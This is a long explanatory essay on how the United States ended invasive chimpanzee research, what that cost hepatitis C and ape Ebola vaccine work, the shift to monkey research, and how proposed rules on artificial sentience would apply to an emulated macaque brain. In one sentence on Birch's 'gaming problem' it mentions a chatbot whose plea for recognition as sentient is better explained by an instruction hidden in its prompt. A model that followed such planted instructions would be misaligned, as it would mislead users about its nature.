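The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service concluded in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing All Chimpanzees as Endangered Species* (2015) that captive chimpanzees could not have a separate status from wild ones under the Endangered Species Act. It reasoned that the Act judges a species by the threats across its "range", which officials have always taken to mean where it lives in the wild, and that captive animals have no separate range. This argument would apply equally to other captive animals and does not depend on chimpanzees'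 minds or the ethics of experiments.

From 14 September 2015, anyone who wanted to do something that might harm a captive chimpanzee needed a permit. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) said it would issue permits only for scientific work that benefited the species in the wild, or for activities that helped chimpanzees breed or survive. In the same announcement, the agency promised to work with biomedical researchers so that they could continue studies that required chimpanzees, but it did not explain how a study of a human disease would meet these conditions.

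Two months after the rule took effect, Collins said the NIH knew of no one who had applied for a permit to do potentially harmful research. This is weak evidence that scientists had lost interest, because two months is a short time to design a study and apply, and by then the largest funder had approved no new biomedical project on chimpanzees for more than two years.

Moving the chimpanzees took much longer than ending the experiments. The NIH sent most of them to Chimp Haven, the federal sanctuary in Louisiana, but its vets judged 44 at Alamogordo too frail to travel, and officials expected them to stay there for life. In November 2024 the agency reversed its decision because the animals' long-serving keepers were about to retire. Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) reports that 21 chimpanzees made the journey over the following months and that another,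 Patricia, died during the transfer. Almost all of the roughly 300 chimpanzees that the NIH owned or supported have now moved. A few remain in Texas, some because they have bonded with a companion too ill to travel. The campaign group Rise for Animals says around forty remain at one Texas centre.

The United States therefore ended invasive chimpanzee research without a statute forbidding it. Breeding ended, the federal government withdrew its funding, the permit rule took effect, and laboratories finally lost their animals. These changes reinforced one another. A future administration could restore the funding quickly, but laboratories would have no chimpanzee colony to experiment on.

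### The hepatitis C vaccine

If ending chimpanzee research harmed human medicine, the harm should appear in work on hepatitis C, because the virus establishes robust infections only in the liver cells of humans and chimpanzees. Nearly 50 million people carry the virus, which damages the liver over decades. There is no vaccine. Since about 2015 doctors have had drugs that cure almost every patient, but a cured person can catch the virus again, and about a million people become infected each year.

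Schwoerer, Carver and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessment of hepatitis C virus permissiveness in iteratively genetically humanized mice* that the halt to chimpanzee research created "a pressing need for alternative models". They list many substitutes, all flawed. Mice with transplanted human liver cells can carry the virus for weeks, but their immune systems must be disabled so that they accept the transplant, which makes them poorly suited to testing vaccines. Related viruses infect horses, rats and New World monkeys, but differ from the hepatitis C virus in the proteins a vaccine would have to target. Tree shrews sometimes catch the human virus, but are hard to breed.

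Schwoerer and colleagues tried to create a mouse with a working immune system that could catch hepatitis C. They gave mice human versions of proteins that the virus uses to enter cells and copy itself, and deleted mouse proteins that keep it out. None of these mice developed an infection. To test whether immunity was blocking the virus, the researchers then moved the altered liver cells into mice without functioning immune cells. A few of those animals had brief or faint infections, but most had none. Ten years after the NIH closed its chimpanzee programme, scientists still had no small animal that could replace chimpanzees in this research.

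Continued research on chimpanzees might not have produced a hepatitis C vaccine. Researchers identified the virus in 1989 and could use chimpanzees for about 25 years afterwards. *Hepatitis C Virus Vaccine Research* (Hartlage and Kapoor, 2021) reports that researchers tested very few candidate vaccines for protection in chimpanzees, with mixed results. Two of the candidates that showed some effect went on to trials in people. Only one vaccine has reached a mid-stage trial of efficacy in humans. Despite promising earlier results, it failed to prevent chronic infection among people who inject drugs.

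Immunologists did learn a good deal from chimpanzees that they could not have learned from patients. In some experiments, scientists temporarily removed particular immune cells from chimpanzees that had already beaten the virus, then infected them again. Animals missing one type of cell took much longer to clear the infection, and animals missing another kept a low level of virus for months. These results showed which parts of the immune system a vaccine should stimulate, but not how to stimulate them well enough in a person.

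Researchers are now preparing to use human volunteers instead of apes. A team led from the University of Oxford plans to infect healthy, consenting adults with hepatitis C, watch whether an experimental vaccine lets them clear the virus, and cure anyone who remains infected. *The HIT Study*, the team's own account, argues that the new drugs make this acceptable, because liver damage takes decades to develop and volunteers would carry the virus for less than six months. The Institute of Medicine's second criterion asked whether researchers could ethically do a study on people, and better drugs have begun to make that possible for hepatitis C.

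The work is at an early stage. An ethics committee approved the first study in January 2026. It will collect infected blood from about ten patients and check it for other diseases, according to ISRCTN's *Hepatitis C Inoculum Trial (HIT)* (2026), an entry in a public register of trials. By July the entry listed the study as recruiting. The study should finish at the end of 2027. A second study would then infect about 20 volunteers to check that the method is safe. Researchers could use the method to test a vaccine only after that second study.

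On that timetable, more than a decade will have passed between the last American chimpanzee experiments and the first vaccine test to replace them. The end of chimpanzee research may have caused a delay that long, but that depends on whether chimpanzees would have sped up a vaccine at all. The Institute of Medicine's committee was evenly split on that question.

Even a modest chance that continued chimpanzee research would have sped up a vaccine matters, because so many people are at risk. Suppose it had a one in ten chance of bringing a vaccine five years sooner. With a million new infections a year, stopping the research would have led to up to 500,000 extra infections in expectation. The real loss would be smaller, since no vaccine reaches everyone or always works, and most infections are now curable. Still, the same evidence makes it defensible to say both that we probably lost nothing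 and that we may have lost a great deal.

### The Ebola vaccine for wild apes

The other well-documented loss was to apes themselves. According to *The Final (Oral Ebola) Vaccine Trial on Captive Chimpanzees?* (Walsh, Kurup and colleagues, 2017), Ebola has killed about a third of the world's gorillas and many chimpanzees. The researchers wanted to protect the survivors with a vaccine hidden in food, because darting shy animals in dense forest is nearly impossible. African wildlife authorities insisted that researchers first test any such vaccine on captive apes.

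Walsh worked at the University of Cambridge. The team could not have run its trial in Britain, and ran it in Louisiana instead. This is among the clearest cases of relocation in ape research, though moving the work to the United States was possible only until American rules changed too.

The vaccine was a weakened rabies virus carrying a gene from Ebola. Six chimpanzees received it by mouth and four by injection. The team took blood over the following weeks to measure antibodies, but did not expose the animals to Ebola. After 28 days, both groups' antibodies blocked an Ebola-like virus about as well as antibodies from vaccinated macaques that had survived Ebola in an earlier study.

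Then the endangered listing took effect, and the team had to stop while antibody levels in the chimpanzees vaccinated by mouth were still rising. Walsh and colleagues calculated that these levels would have matched the macaques' peak between days 51 and 57, but could not check this.

The permit system was meant to allow studies like this one, since they would benefit chimpanzees in the wild. But Walsh and colleagues expected theirs to be the last, because soon nobody who held chimpanzees would be willing to take part. Laboratories were sending their chimpanzees to sanctuaries, which oppose invasive research on principle. Zoos had suitable facilities and sympathised with the aim, but feared the public reaction.

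Walsh and colleagues also disputed the claim that laboratory life amounts to torture for a chimpanzee. Their animals lost at most about 2 per cent of their body weight, and blood signs of stress rose around the time of sedation and then fell. In the chimpanzees that came forward voluntarily for sedation, blood sugar rose about as much as it does in students awaiting an exam. But these measurements come from ten animals over about five weeks, and blood sugar is a poor guide to how a chimpanzee feels about decades in a cage. More measurements might settle some of the disagreement between critics and defenders.

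The listing did not end the project to vaccinate wild apes. The team was already testing baits on wild animals, and it also planned a vaccine that would survive tropical heat and ways to check immunity without drawing blood. None of this requires captive chimpanzees. Macaques could show whether the oral vaccine protects against Ebola itself, though Walsh and colleagues estimated that a trial in a maximum-security laboratory would cost as much as all the other work combined. Delivery had been an obstacle long before the listing. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes*, from 2011, found only two cases of anyone vaccinating a whole population of wild apes, although 16 licensed human vaccines might have protected them.

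Conservationists lost a safety check. If African authorities still require a test on captive apes, the developers of the next vaccine will have nowhere to do it. They must either persuade the authorities to waive the requirement or give an untested vaccine to the endangered animals it is meant to save.

### Did the work move to monkeys?

Monkeys were an obvious substitute for chimpanzees, and the Institute of Medicine named other primates among the alternatives that had made chimpanzees less necessary. Overall figures for monkey use are not enough to establish whether researchers switched to monkeys. Campaigners estimated that European laboratories used about 10,000 primates a year in the early 2000s, according to *Austria moves towards ban on ape experiments* (Times Higher Education, 2005). Britain was the largest user in 1999, with 3,191. The EU counted between 7,000 and 9,000 a year in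 the late 2010s.

The number of primates used in US laboratories rose after chimpanzee research ended there in 2015. Laboratories used nearly 76,000 in 2017, a record and 22 per cent more than in 2015, according to government figures that Science reported in 2018.

The chimpanzees were too few to explain the rise, though the timing is suggestive. The increase of about 14,000 animals in two years was some 15 times the population of American research chimpanzees in 2011. Growing demand for monkeys in research on HIV, Alzheimer's disease and addiction is a likelier cause. The figures do show that restrictions on apes did not lead to a general retreat from experiments on primates. When Collins closed the chimpanzee programme, he said the NIH would go on supporting research with other primates.

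Scientists who defended monkey research had feared that it would be restricted too. In 2008 Simon Festing of the Research Defence Society, a British lobby group, warned of a strong push to restrict the use of monkeys in any way possible. A week earlier, politicians in the German city of Bremen had moved to halt Andreas Kreiter's brain experiments on macaques. German courts later let Kreiter continue, and the EU's 2010 directive still allowed basic research on monkeys.

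### Human genes in monkey brains

A dispute over genetic engineering shows more directly how protecting apes can leave monkeys unprotected. Researchers have compared genomes to find stretches of DNA that changed during human evolution, and one way to study what these stretches do is to put the human version into another primate. In *The ethics of using transgenic non-human primates to study what makes us human* (2010), Coors and colleagues argued that apes' similarity to us would make them the most informative subjects but also the most likely to suffer harm. They concluded that such work is unacceptable in apes, and that regulators should treat apes differently from other primates in this field.

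*Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny of brain development* (Shi et al., 2019) describes an experiment of this type on rhesus macaques, led from the Kunming Institute of Zoology in China. MCPH1 helps to control brain growth, and damage to it in people causes microcephaly, an abnormally small head and brain. The team used a virus to insert the human version of the gene into monkey embryos and produced 11 altered monkeys, eight in the first generation and three in the second.

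The altered monkeys' brains did not grow larger, but their neurons matured more slowly, as human neurons do compared with those of other primates. The animals were also faster and more accurate than ordinary macaques on a short-term memory test, in which they had to recognise a picture after a delay. Only five of the 11 survived to be tested, so the difference in memory could easily be due to chance or to differences in how the animals grew up.

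Coors and colleagues drew the line at apes, so their position allowed this experiment. But if, as they argued, making an animal more like a human increases the harm it can suffer, then a monkey altered in that way loses some of the difference that made the experiment acceptable. One added gene probably makes a macaque's mind almost no more human, but nobody has said how many added genes would be too many.

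The Kunming work shows only that when a rule is defined by species, researchers remain free to pursue the same question in the nearest species it does not cover. No laboratory had been doing this work in apes, so it did not move from apes to monkeys. A Western ban did not drive it to China either.

### China's rules, and one laboratory that moved

China regulates experiments on monkeys. National regulations that date from 1988 require laboratories to have licences to breed or use research animals. In 2006 the science ministry issued guidance that limits the use of primates to experiments for which no other animal will do. As written, this is close to the EU's test. The guidance also says that apes should in principle be kept after an experiment until they die naturally, rather than killed.

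The main difference is that a public authority approves each project in the EU, while in China, as in the United States, a committee at the laboratory's own institution usually judges a project's ethics. Chinese guidance also has less force than a statute, and outsiders can rarely see how strictly a given institute applies it. Chinese researchers also have more monkeys to work with, because the country has bred macaques on a large scale for decades.

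At least one prominent European laboratory has moved to China. Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, used macaques to study vision and brain imaging. After activists released undercover film of his animals in 2014, he faced years of threats and a prosecution for mistreatment that ended without a trial. He gave up monkey research in Germany, and in 2020 he announced he would move to Shanghai to run a new primate research centre with Mu-ming Poo, who now chairs the international primate mapping consortium.

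Logothetis left because of public hostility and his institution's response to it. German law still permitted experiments on macaques throughout this period. His case is better evidence of relocation than anything in the history of the ape bans, and it involves the kind of work that mapping a macaque's brain requires. But it is a single case, and most European monkey researchers have stayed.

### American and British cuts to monkey research

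In 2025 the American and British governments began to reduce experiments on monkeys. In April the US Food and Drug Administration said it would phase out its requirement that antibody drugs be tested on animals, often monkeys. The NIH launched an initiative to favour methods based on human cells, tissues and computer models, and in July it said it would stop issuing research calls open only to animal studies. In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved to end its own work on about 200 macaques. The same month, the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. One of its aims is to reduce the use of dogs and primates by 2030 in studies that track how a drug moves through the body.

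Most of these measures concern drug testing and infectious disease rather than the brain. Neuroscientists are more exposed to changes at the NIH, which pays for much of their work. Two of them, Miller and Tsao, object in The Transmitter's *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future* that cell cultures and computer models cannot reproduce the activity of a whole primate brain, and that the proposed substitutes are neither new nor able to replace animals on their own.

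Miller and Tsao's best example is brain implants that let paralysed people control a robotic arm or help people who cannot speak to communicate. Engineers could build these because decades of recordings from monkeys had shown how neurons represent movement. Miller and Tsao say companies would not have paid for that early work, since nobody could foresee its commercial value, and that companies keep their results to themselves. Monkey brain research takes up less than 1 per cent of the NIH's budget.

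They also credit research on monkey vision with inspiring the artificial neural networks behind modern AI. This is partly true, but the classic experiments that influenced those networks used cats as well as monkeys, and engineers have since made most of their progress without new animal data. The claim that future AI depends on monkey research is much more speculative than the claim about implants.

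By the end, chimpanzee research had no comparable defence. The Institute of Medicine could point to alternatives, including monkeys, for almost everything laboratories were doing with chimpanzees. The only alternative for neuroscientists who use macaques is another monkey, the marmoset. A government that cut their funding as far as the NIH cut funding for chimpanzee research would therefore stop far more research and meet far more resistance.

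Miller and Tsao warn that the work would go to China, which they say has 23 government-backed monkey research facilities, compared with seven national primate centres in the United States. These figures show that China has the capacity to take on such work, but they are weak evidence that American cuts would move it there, because China was expanding its facilities well before 2025 and the figures don't include how many monkeys or scientists each facility holds. Monkey researchers also have an obvious interest in arguing that rivals will overtake any country that cuts their funding. Still, American monkey researchers who lose their funding can apply for more in China, whereas by 2015 American laboratories that lost their chimpanzees had almost nowhere else to go.

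## Proposed rules against artificial sentience, applied to an emulated monkey

Laws on animal experiments cover only living animals, so they would not limit what a laboratory did to an emulated macaque. Several philosophers have proposed rules that could, ranging from a worldwide ban on certain research to advice on treating virtual animals. They were mostly thinking of AI in general, or of emulated mice and insects, so applying each proposal to a monkey takes some interpretation.

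Nobody can emulate a monkey's brain yet, but suppose a laboratory has copied one macaque's brain neuron by neuron and runs the copy in a virtual body. The virtual monkey behaves as the living one did. It grooms familiar companions. When it touches a hot surface, it grimaces and pulls its hand away, and it later avoids the place where it burned itself. The laboratory built it to study Parkinson's disease and is not interested in whether it is conscious.

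### Why a monkey is easier to judge than a chatbot

Birch says that for a system to be a sentience candidate, there must be a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He argues that a complete emulation of an insect, fish or mouse would qualify if it showed the behaviour that made the original animal a candidate, whether its body was virtual or robotic. The same reasoning applies to an emulated macaque.

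Precautions are easier to design for an emulated macaque than for most imaginable AI systems, because vets and keepers know a good deal about what distresses monkeys. They would know, for example, not to leave the virtual monkey alone for weeks. But they might miss problems that no living monkey has, such as constant nausea caused by a scanning error.

Chatbots are much harder to judge because of what Birch calls the gaming problem. Any list of signs of sentience covers only a few of the effects of sentience, and a system can reproduce those effects without feeling anything. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show pained expressions when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only converts pressure into a programmed expression, but a visitor might still be horrified to see it.

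A language model learns from an enormous body of human writing, including people's reports of their feelings and discussions of what makes such reports convincing. If the model generates a statement that it is miserable, it may be miserable, or it may be continuing a familiar pattern of text. Birch imagines someone asking a chatbot for a soldering iron advertisement and receiving a plea to recognise the chatbot as sentient instead. He would count this as only very weak evidence of sentience, because an instruction hidden in the prompt would better explain it.

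A living monkey does not know which behaviour persuades humans that it is in pain. If it guards an injured hand, the best explanation is that the hand hurts. The emulation guards its hand because it has the same arrangement of neurons, not because it has learned from human descriptions of pain. Birch therefore thinks we should take the emulation's behaviour at face value, as we do the animal's. In Strickland's interview with him, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he called emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

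Birch's argument depends on how faithfully the emulation copies the brain. Modellers with incomplete data adjust their models until the results look right, as happened with the wiring of the 2018 macaque model. If a team adjusted a virtual monkey until it grimaced at the right moments, its grimaces would not be evidence of pain. Birch accepts that some systems have the gaming problem to an intermediate degree, and a partly adjusted emulation would presumably be one of them. A regulator should therefore ask which behaviours the developers used to tune the model, and give more weight to behaviours they did not use.

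### A ban until 2050

The strictest proposal comes from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and was frustrated that it dismissed long-term risks as science fiction. He fears, among other things, an "explosion" of suffering, in which people create vast numbers of artificial beings that can suffer, and either fail to notice or do not care. Birch compares this to industrial chicken farming, which governments could have prevented fairly easily in the 1950s but would now find very hard to reverse.

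Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness on "post-biotic carrier systems" (roughly, non-living hardware). He also proposes a research programme to refine the ban as evidence comes in.

The Parkinson's laboratory doesn't aim to create consciousness, so the ban would apply only if the laboratory knowingly risked doing so, which depends on what its members believe. Read literally, the ban would stop neuroscientists thoughtful enough to take seriously the possibility that computers can feel, but allow identical work by neuroscientists who are sure that computers can't. Birch objects that we don't excuse a drunk driver because he believes he is driving safely.

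For emulations, the law could deal with this by covering anyone who knows of the risk or ought to know of it. A team that sets out to reproduce the workings of a monkey's brain can hardly claim it never considered that it might reproduce the monkey's feelings too. The same wording would be much less useful for other AI research because, as Birch points out, nobody understands sentience well enough to specify which projects carry an unacceptable risk.

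The ban would probably not affect most brain mapping. Slicing and photographing a dead macaque's brain creates nothing that could feel, and the people who do it usually want the map for purposes other than emulation. The ban would clearly apply once someone planned to run an emulation, and it might apply sooner to a team that announced from the start that it was mapping a brain in order to emulate it.

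*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) proposes a narrower moratorium that governments could amend or repeal before 2050. It would cover research explicitly aimed at building conscious AI. The Parkinson's laboratory does not have that aim, but the moratorium might also cover research of strategic relevance to conscious AI, such as work on giving a system self-awareness or states that feel good or bad. A working macaque emulation could therefore be covered, because it would have to include the circuits behind pain, hunger and reward. Metzinger would presumably want the broader reading. In the Sentience Institute interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should always err on the side of caution.

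### A moratorium on emulations, or a licence

Birch considers a moratorium with a clearer boundary. It would cover any work that could plausibly lead to a sentience candidate, including neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is itself a candidate. It would also cover the artificial evolution of virtual nervous systems and attempts to build a system that meets the minimum requirements of some theory of consciousness.

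This version of the moratorium would apply to the emulated macaque whatever the laboratory believed or intended. Because Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, it would also forbid a complete emulation of an adult fruit fly, which researchers expect to achieve decades before a macaque. It would not cover an emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which he does not count as a candidate, or the 2018 model of the macaque's visual cortex, which does not copy any animal's neurons one by one.

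Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animals, so a ban would not cost industry much. It would hold back science, because researchers could manipulate an emulation more finely than a real brain. Living animals might also lose out, since emulations might eventually replace them in laboratories. He thinks a moratorium deserves discussion but may go further than necessary, and he leans towards licences.

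Under his licensing scheme, a company would need a licence if it tried to create an artificial sentience candidate, or if its work carried even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get the licence, it would have to sign up to a code of good practice. His tentative suggestions for the code are:

1. The developer explains how the possible benefits balance the risks.
2. An independent panel evaluates that explanation.
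3. The developer immediately publishes any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal.
4. The developer discloses what work it is doing, and how many sentience candidates of each type it is creating.

The Parkinson's laboratory could probably satisfy the first two requirements, much as it would for surgery on a living macaque. The third would give valuable early warning about a system that nobody expected to be sentient, but it fits this case badly because a faithful copy of a macaque would produce publishable signs of sentience from its first hour.

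The fourth requirement would matter more than it does for living animals, because a laboratory could copy a virtual monkey's file in moments, while a breeding colony takes years to grow. Hardware would limit the number of running copies at first, since each would need a great many processors. As computers became cheaper, laboratories could run more copies, and an inspector would need to know how many were running and for how long.

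Birch's wording also leaves a gap, because it refers to "companies". State institutes and universities do most of the mapping of macaque brains and would be likely to attempt the first emulation. The omission is probably unintended, since he models the scheme on the licensing of animal research, which covers such institutions. But a law that copied his sentence word for word would still leave them out.

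He wants citizens' assemblies to choose between options like these by asking whether each measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more restrictive than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats other risks. A ban on emulated macaques would be hard to defend as consistent in any country that licenses brain surgery on living ones. Its supporters could reply that living monkeys can't be copied by the million, so the worst outcome for emulated ones is much worse.

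### The same protection as the animal

The American philosopher Susan Schneider would let development continue but give legal protection to the systems it produces. Birch quotes three proposals from her. Developers should regularly test sophisticated, general-purpose AI systems for consciousness. A system that is conscious should have the same legal protections as other sentient beings. A system should also have those protections if we are uncertain but have some reason to believe it is conscious.

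Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it about ghosts, reincarnation and swapped bodies. They reasoned that a conscious being would grasp such ideas more easily than an equally intelligent machine with no experiences. The test would not work on a monkey, since even a living macaque cannot answer questions. But Schneider's third proposal would still protect an emulated macaque, because its behaviour gives us some reason to think it is conscious.

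Birch objects that equal protection can mean very little. In a country whose laws ignore laboratory rats, a developer could give an AI system the same protection as a rat and owe it nothing. With an emulation, it is at least clear which animal to use for comparison. An emulated macaque would get the same protection as a macaque. In the European Union, that would require outside approval of each project, but in China it usually would not.

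Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, reaches a similar position on ethical grounds. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he advises people to presume that an emulation might have whatever mental properties the original had, and to treat it accordingly.

If governments applied this principle to their present animal laws, the ape bans in the EU and Britain would prohibit almost any experiment that might hurt an emulated chimpanzee. Researchers could do such experiments on an emulated macaque if they had a licence. They would need no permission merely to watch either animal in a comfortable virtual forest.

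The principle would also remove one of the main reasons for building virtual laboratory animals. At present, EU law would favour an emulation over a live animal. If the law treated an emulated macaque as equal to a living one, replacing the living one would not reduce the number of animals used.

Even so, a virtual monkey could be much easier to spare from harm. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. An operator might be able to silence the relevant neurons without the side effects of a drug. The monkey would no longer behave exactly as the original did, which would ruin a study of pain but might not matter for a study of vision. A licence could require developers to remove pain whenever the research does not depend on it.

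Death is harder to compare. Animal law generally lets laboratories kill their animals humanely, while Sandberg notes that an operator can restore a deleted emulation from a backup, so that it suffers only a "partial death" and loses its memories since the last save. Backups do not make pain acceptable, because restoring yesterday's monkey erases its memory of a burn but does not change the fact that the burn hurt. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg has called for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals and suggested that an experiment too painful for a real animal may be too painful for its emulation.

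### Who controls a virtual monkey?

Even if developers could prevent needless suffering, the emulation would remain completely in their power. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts with the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A being is less vulnerable if several independent parties could supply what it needs, if the need is less important, or if rules limit the supplier's freedom to refuse.

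A living laboratory macaque is already highly vulnerable by this measure, because it depends on its keepers for food and company. An emulated macaque would depend on its operators for these and also for its body, its surroundings and the hardware it runs on. Anyone with access to the computer could change its mental state, delete it or copy it without leaving a trace. Inspectors would have more trouble finding a copy on an employee's private server than counting caged monkeys.

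To decide whether creating such a being is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen human embryo into a child, but will also give one man a device that can alter the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. Accepting the offer seems fine in a world where everyone always acts justly, but it would be monstrous in a world of cruel people. The man has the same power in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on whether we can expect anyone to abuse it.

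He therefore sees the protection of emulations, both humanlike and animal, as mainly a problem of designing institutions. He favours competing centres of authority over a single one, unlike Birch, whose scheme relies on a licensing system run or backed by government. Competition seems more promising for emulated people, who might be able to ask for a better host, than for emulated macaques, which could not compare institutions or complain about their own. It would help a macaque only if people with the right to inspect the laboratory acted on its behalf.

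### Could a computer feel anything?

All of these proposals assume a realistic possibility that software can feel, which some philosophers and scientists deny. The American philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulating a storm leaves nobody wet, and that a computer simulating a mind need not have one. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) accuses Metzinger of a category error, or treating one kind of thing as if it were another. That accusation holds only if software cannot feel, which is the point in dispute.

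Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, offers a possible reason. Neurons constantly convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If consciousness requires this conversion to happen in the brain's own materials, a program that tracked only the firing of neurons would omit something essential. On the other side, Tyler Bancroft argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can represent their activity to any degree of precision and a computer can calculate the results. He concludes that we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. Searle's storm does not refute this modest conclusion, because nobody knows whether feeling is more like wetness, which a simulated storm does not produce, or more like arithmetic, which a computer really does perform.

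A more specific reason for doubt comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways they would not if the system were divided. The theory's measure of this, Φ (phi), applies to physical parts such as neurons or transistors rather than to the program they run. In a macaque's cortex, each neuron affects thousands of others, many of which affect it in return, so Φ should be high. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the wiring is the same whether the processor is emulating a monkey or calculating a payroll. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch infer that even a perfect brain emulation on such a computer would have almost no experience.

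They would judge some brain-like hardware differently. If engineers built each electronic neuron as a separate circuit and connected the circuits as the brain connects its neurons, Φ could be high. Darwin Monkey's maker calls it brain-like, but many neuromorphic chips use a single circuit to calculate many neurons in turn, so someone would have to examine how Darwin Monkey's circuits affect one another.

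A regulator who accepted this theory would have to license the machine as well as the program, because moving the emulated macaque from graphics processors to the right kind of chip could make an unfeeling model sentient without changing its behaviour. But the theory is highly controversial. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, though many of their colleagues thought the charge unfair.

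An emulated macaque would do little to settle whether emulations can be conscious. It couldn't answer questions about its experience, and its behavior wouldn't persuade supporters of integrated information theory, who already expect an unconscious emulation to behave exactly like the animal. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophically useful evidence might have to wait for a human emulation, because people could ask it whether it felt conscious or was in pain.

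Regulators would therefore have to act without knowing whether the emulation could feel. If there were only a one in ten chance that it could, a painful experiment on 1,000 copies would be as bad in expectation as the same experiment on 100 living monkeys. Doubts about machine sentience are a better argument for allowing valuable research under a licence than for having no rules.

### Would a ban amount to a pause on AI?

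Other critics accept that machines might become sentient but object to the consequences of preventing it. Sentience seems to have appeared in many branches of the animal kingdom, which suggests that it is useful. Advanced AI systems might therefore develop it without anyone intending it, especially if they learn from human data. In that case, banning sentient AI would mean banning advanced AI. This would delay medical and other advances, and enforcing the ban for decades could require intrusive surveillance.

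According to *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026), Metzinger acknowledges that consciousness could emerge as an unintended result of work on AI's capabilities. Birch says that a moratorium that included large language models and other systems with the same basic design would cover virtually the whole AI industry. He told Strickland that a moratorium on all AI would be "unimaginably hard to achieve at this point".

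This is a serious objection to a general ban, but it has little force against a rule about animal emulations. A regulator can tell a copy of a macaque's brain from a chatbot without any theory of consciousness, and banning such copies would not slow the development of chatbots. But a rule limited to emulations would miss the systems most people are arguing about. Birch describes the result as an oddly shaped net that would catch some very simple programs and miss the most intelligent ones.

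A ban could also prevent research that would reduce suffering. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that well-targeted studies could reveal what causes pleasure or suffering in a particular kind of system, and so help developers avoid the suffering. It adds that these benefits must be weighed against the danger that the same studies help someone create beings that others then mistreat.

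With an emulated macaque, the conflict would arise as soon as the developers checked the emulation's accuracy. To show that the copy responded to injury as the original had, they would have to injure it, which would hurt it if it was sentient. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* describes the same problem for AI in general, where researchers may learn that their subject needed protection only after running harmful tests on it. The macaque's developers could at least set limits beforehand by treating the copy as they would a living monkey.

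### The law and public opinion in 2026

As of October 2026, no government is known to have adopted a binding rule against creating artificial sentience. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans certain uses of AI, such as some forms of manipulation and social scoring, because they harm people, but it does not ban creating a system that can suffer. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so it would not apply to the Parkinson's laboratory's monkey.

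Some American states have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Neither law would necessarily prevent welfare rules for an emulated macaque, since living macaques have legal protection without being persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to declare AI systems nonsentient by law. If a court treated an emulation as an AI system, such a declaration would be much harder to reconcile with Schneider's or Sandberg's approach, because it would settle in advance the question on which they urge caution.

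The American public appears more willing to restrict the technology than legislators have been. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 69 per cent of adults supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. About one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient.

These answers are weak evidence of what people would think about an emulated monkey. The question about a ban mentioned robots and AI, which probably made many people think of humanlike machines or chatbots. Respondents also did not have to weigh a ban against medical research or the lives of laboratory animals. Someone could consistently oppose sentient robots and still prefer an experiment on an emulated macaque to the same experiment on a living one.

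## Would primate emulation be where such rules stop progress?

Rules against artificial sentience could interrupt brain emulation anywhere between the fruit fly and the human. Monkeys look like a natural place for that to happen, because they are close enough to us to attract sympathy and cannot agree to what researchers do to them. Neither Birch nor Metzinger argues that emulation would stop there, and no other author seems to have defended the claim in detail, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

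1. Researchers will emulate a monkey's brain before a human's.
2. More people will believe that an emulated monkey can feel than will believe it of an emulated mouse or fish.
3. Law and custom already protect monkeys more than mice and fish.
4. Halting the work at monkeys would be cheap and enforceable, because few facilities could do it and it has little commercial value.
5. The countries doing the work would comply.
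6. Rules against artificial sentience would therefore most plausibly stop progress at primates.

"Stop" here means that the work ends everywhere, not that it is delayed or moves to another country. The five premises can each be plausible and still lead to an improbable conclusion. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17 per cent. The combined figure should be somewhat higher, because sympathy and legal protection tend to go together and so the premises aren't independent.

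### Do monkeys have to come first?

Scientists will probably try to emulate animals before humans, as Live Science reported in its account of Sandberg's work, but those animals need not include monkeys. When Birch imagines the successors to OpenWorm, he names a fruit fly, a zebrafish and a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend a strategy with no monkey stage, in which scientists collect complete data on worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies to learn which biological details matter, while engineers develop cheaper methods for mammals.

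The best reason to emulate a primate before a human is caution. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that scanned a person and then found it had failed to record some essential molecule could not scan that brain again. A trial on a macaque might expose the mistake first, while a trial on a mouse might not if the missing detail mattered only in primates.

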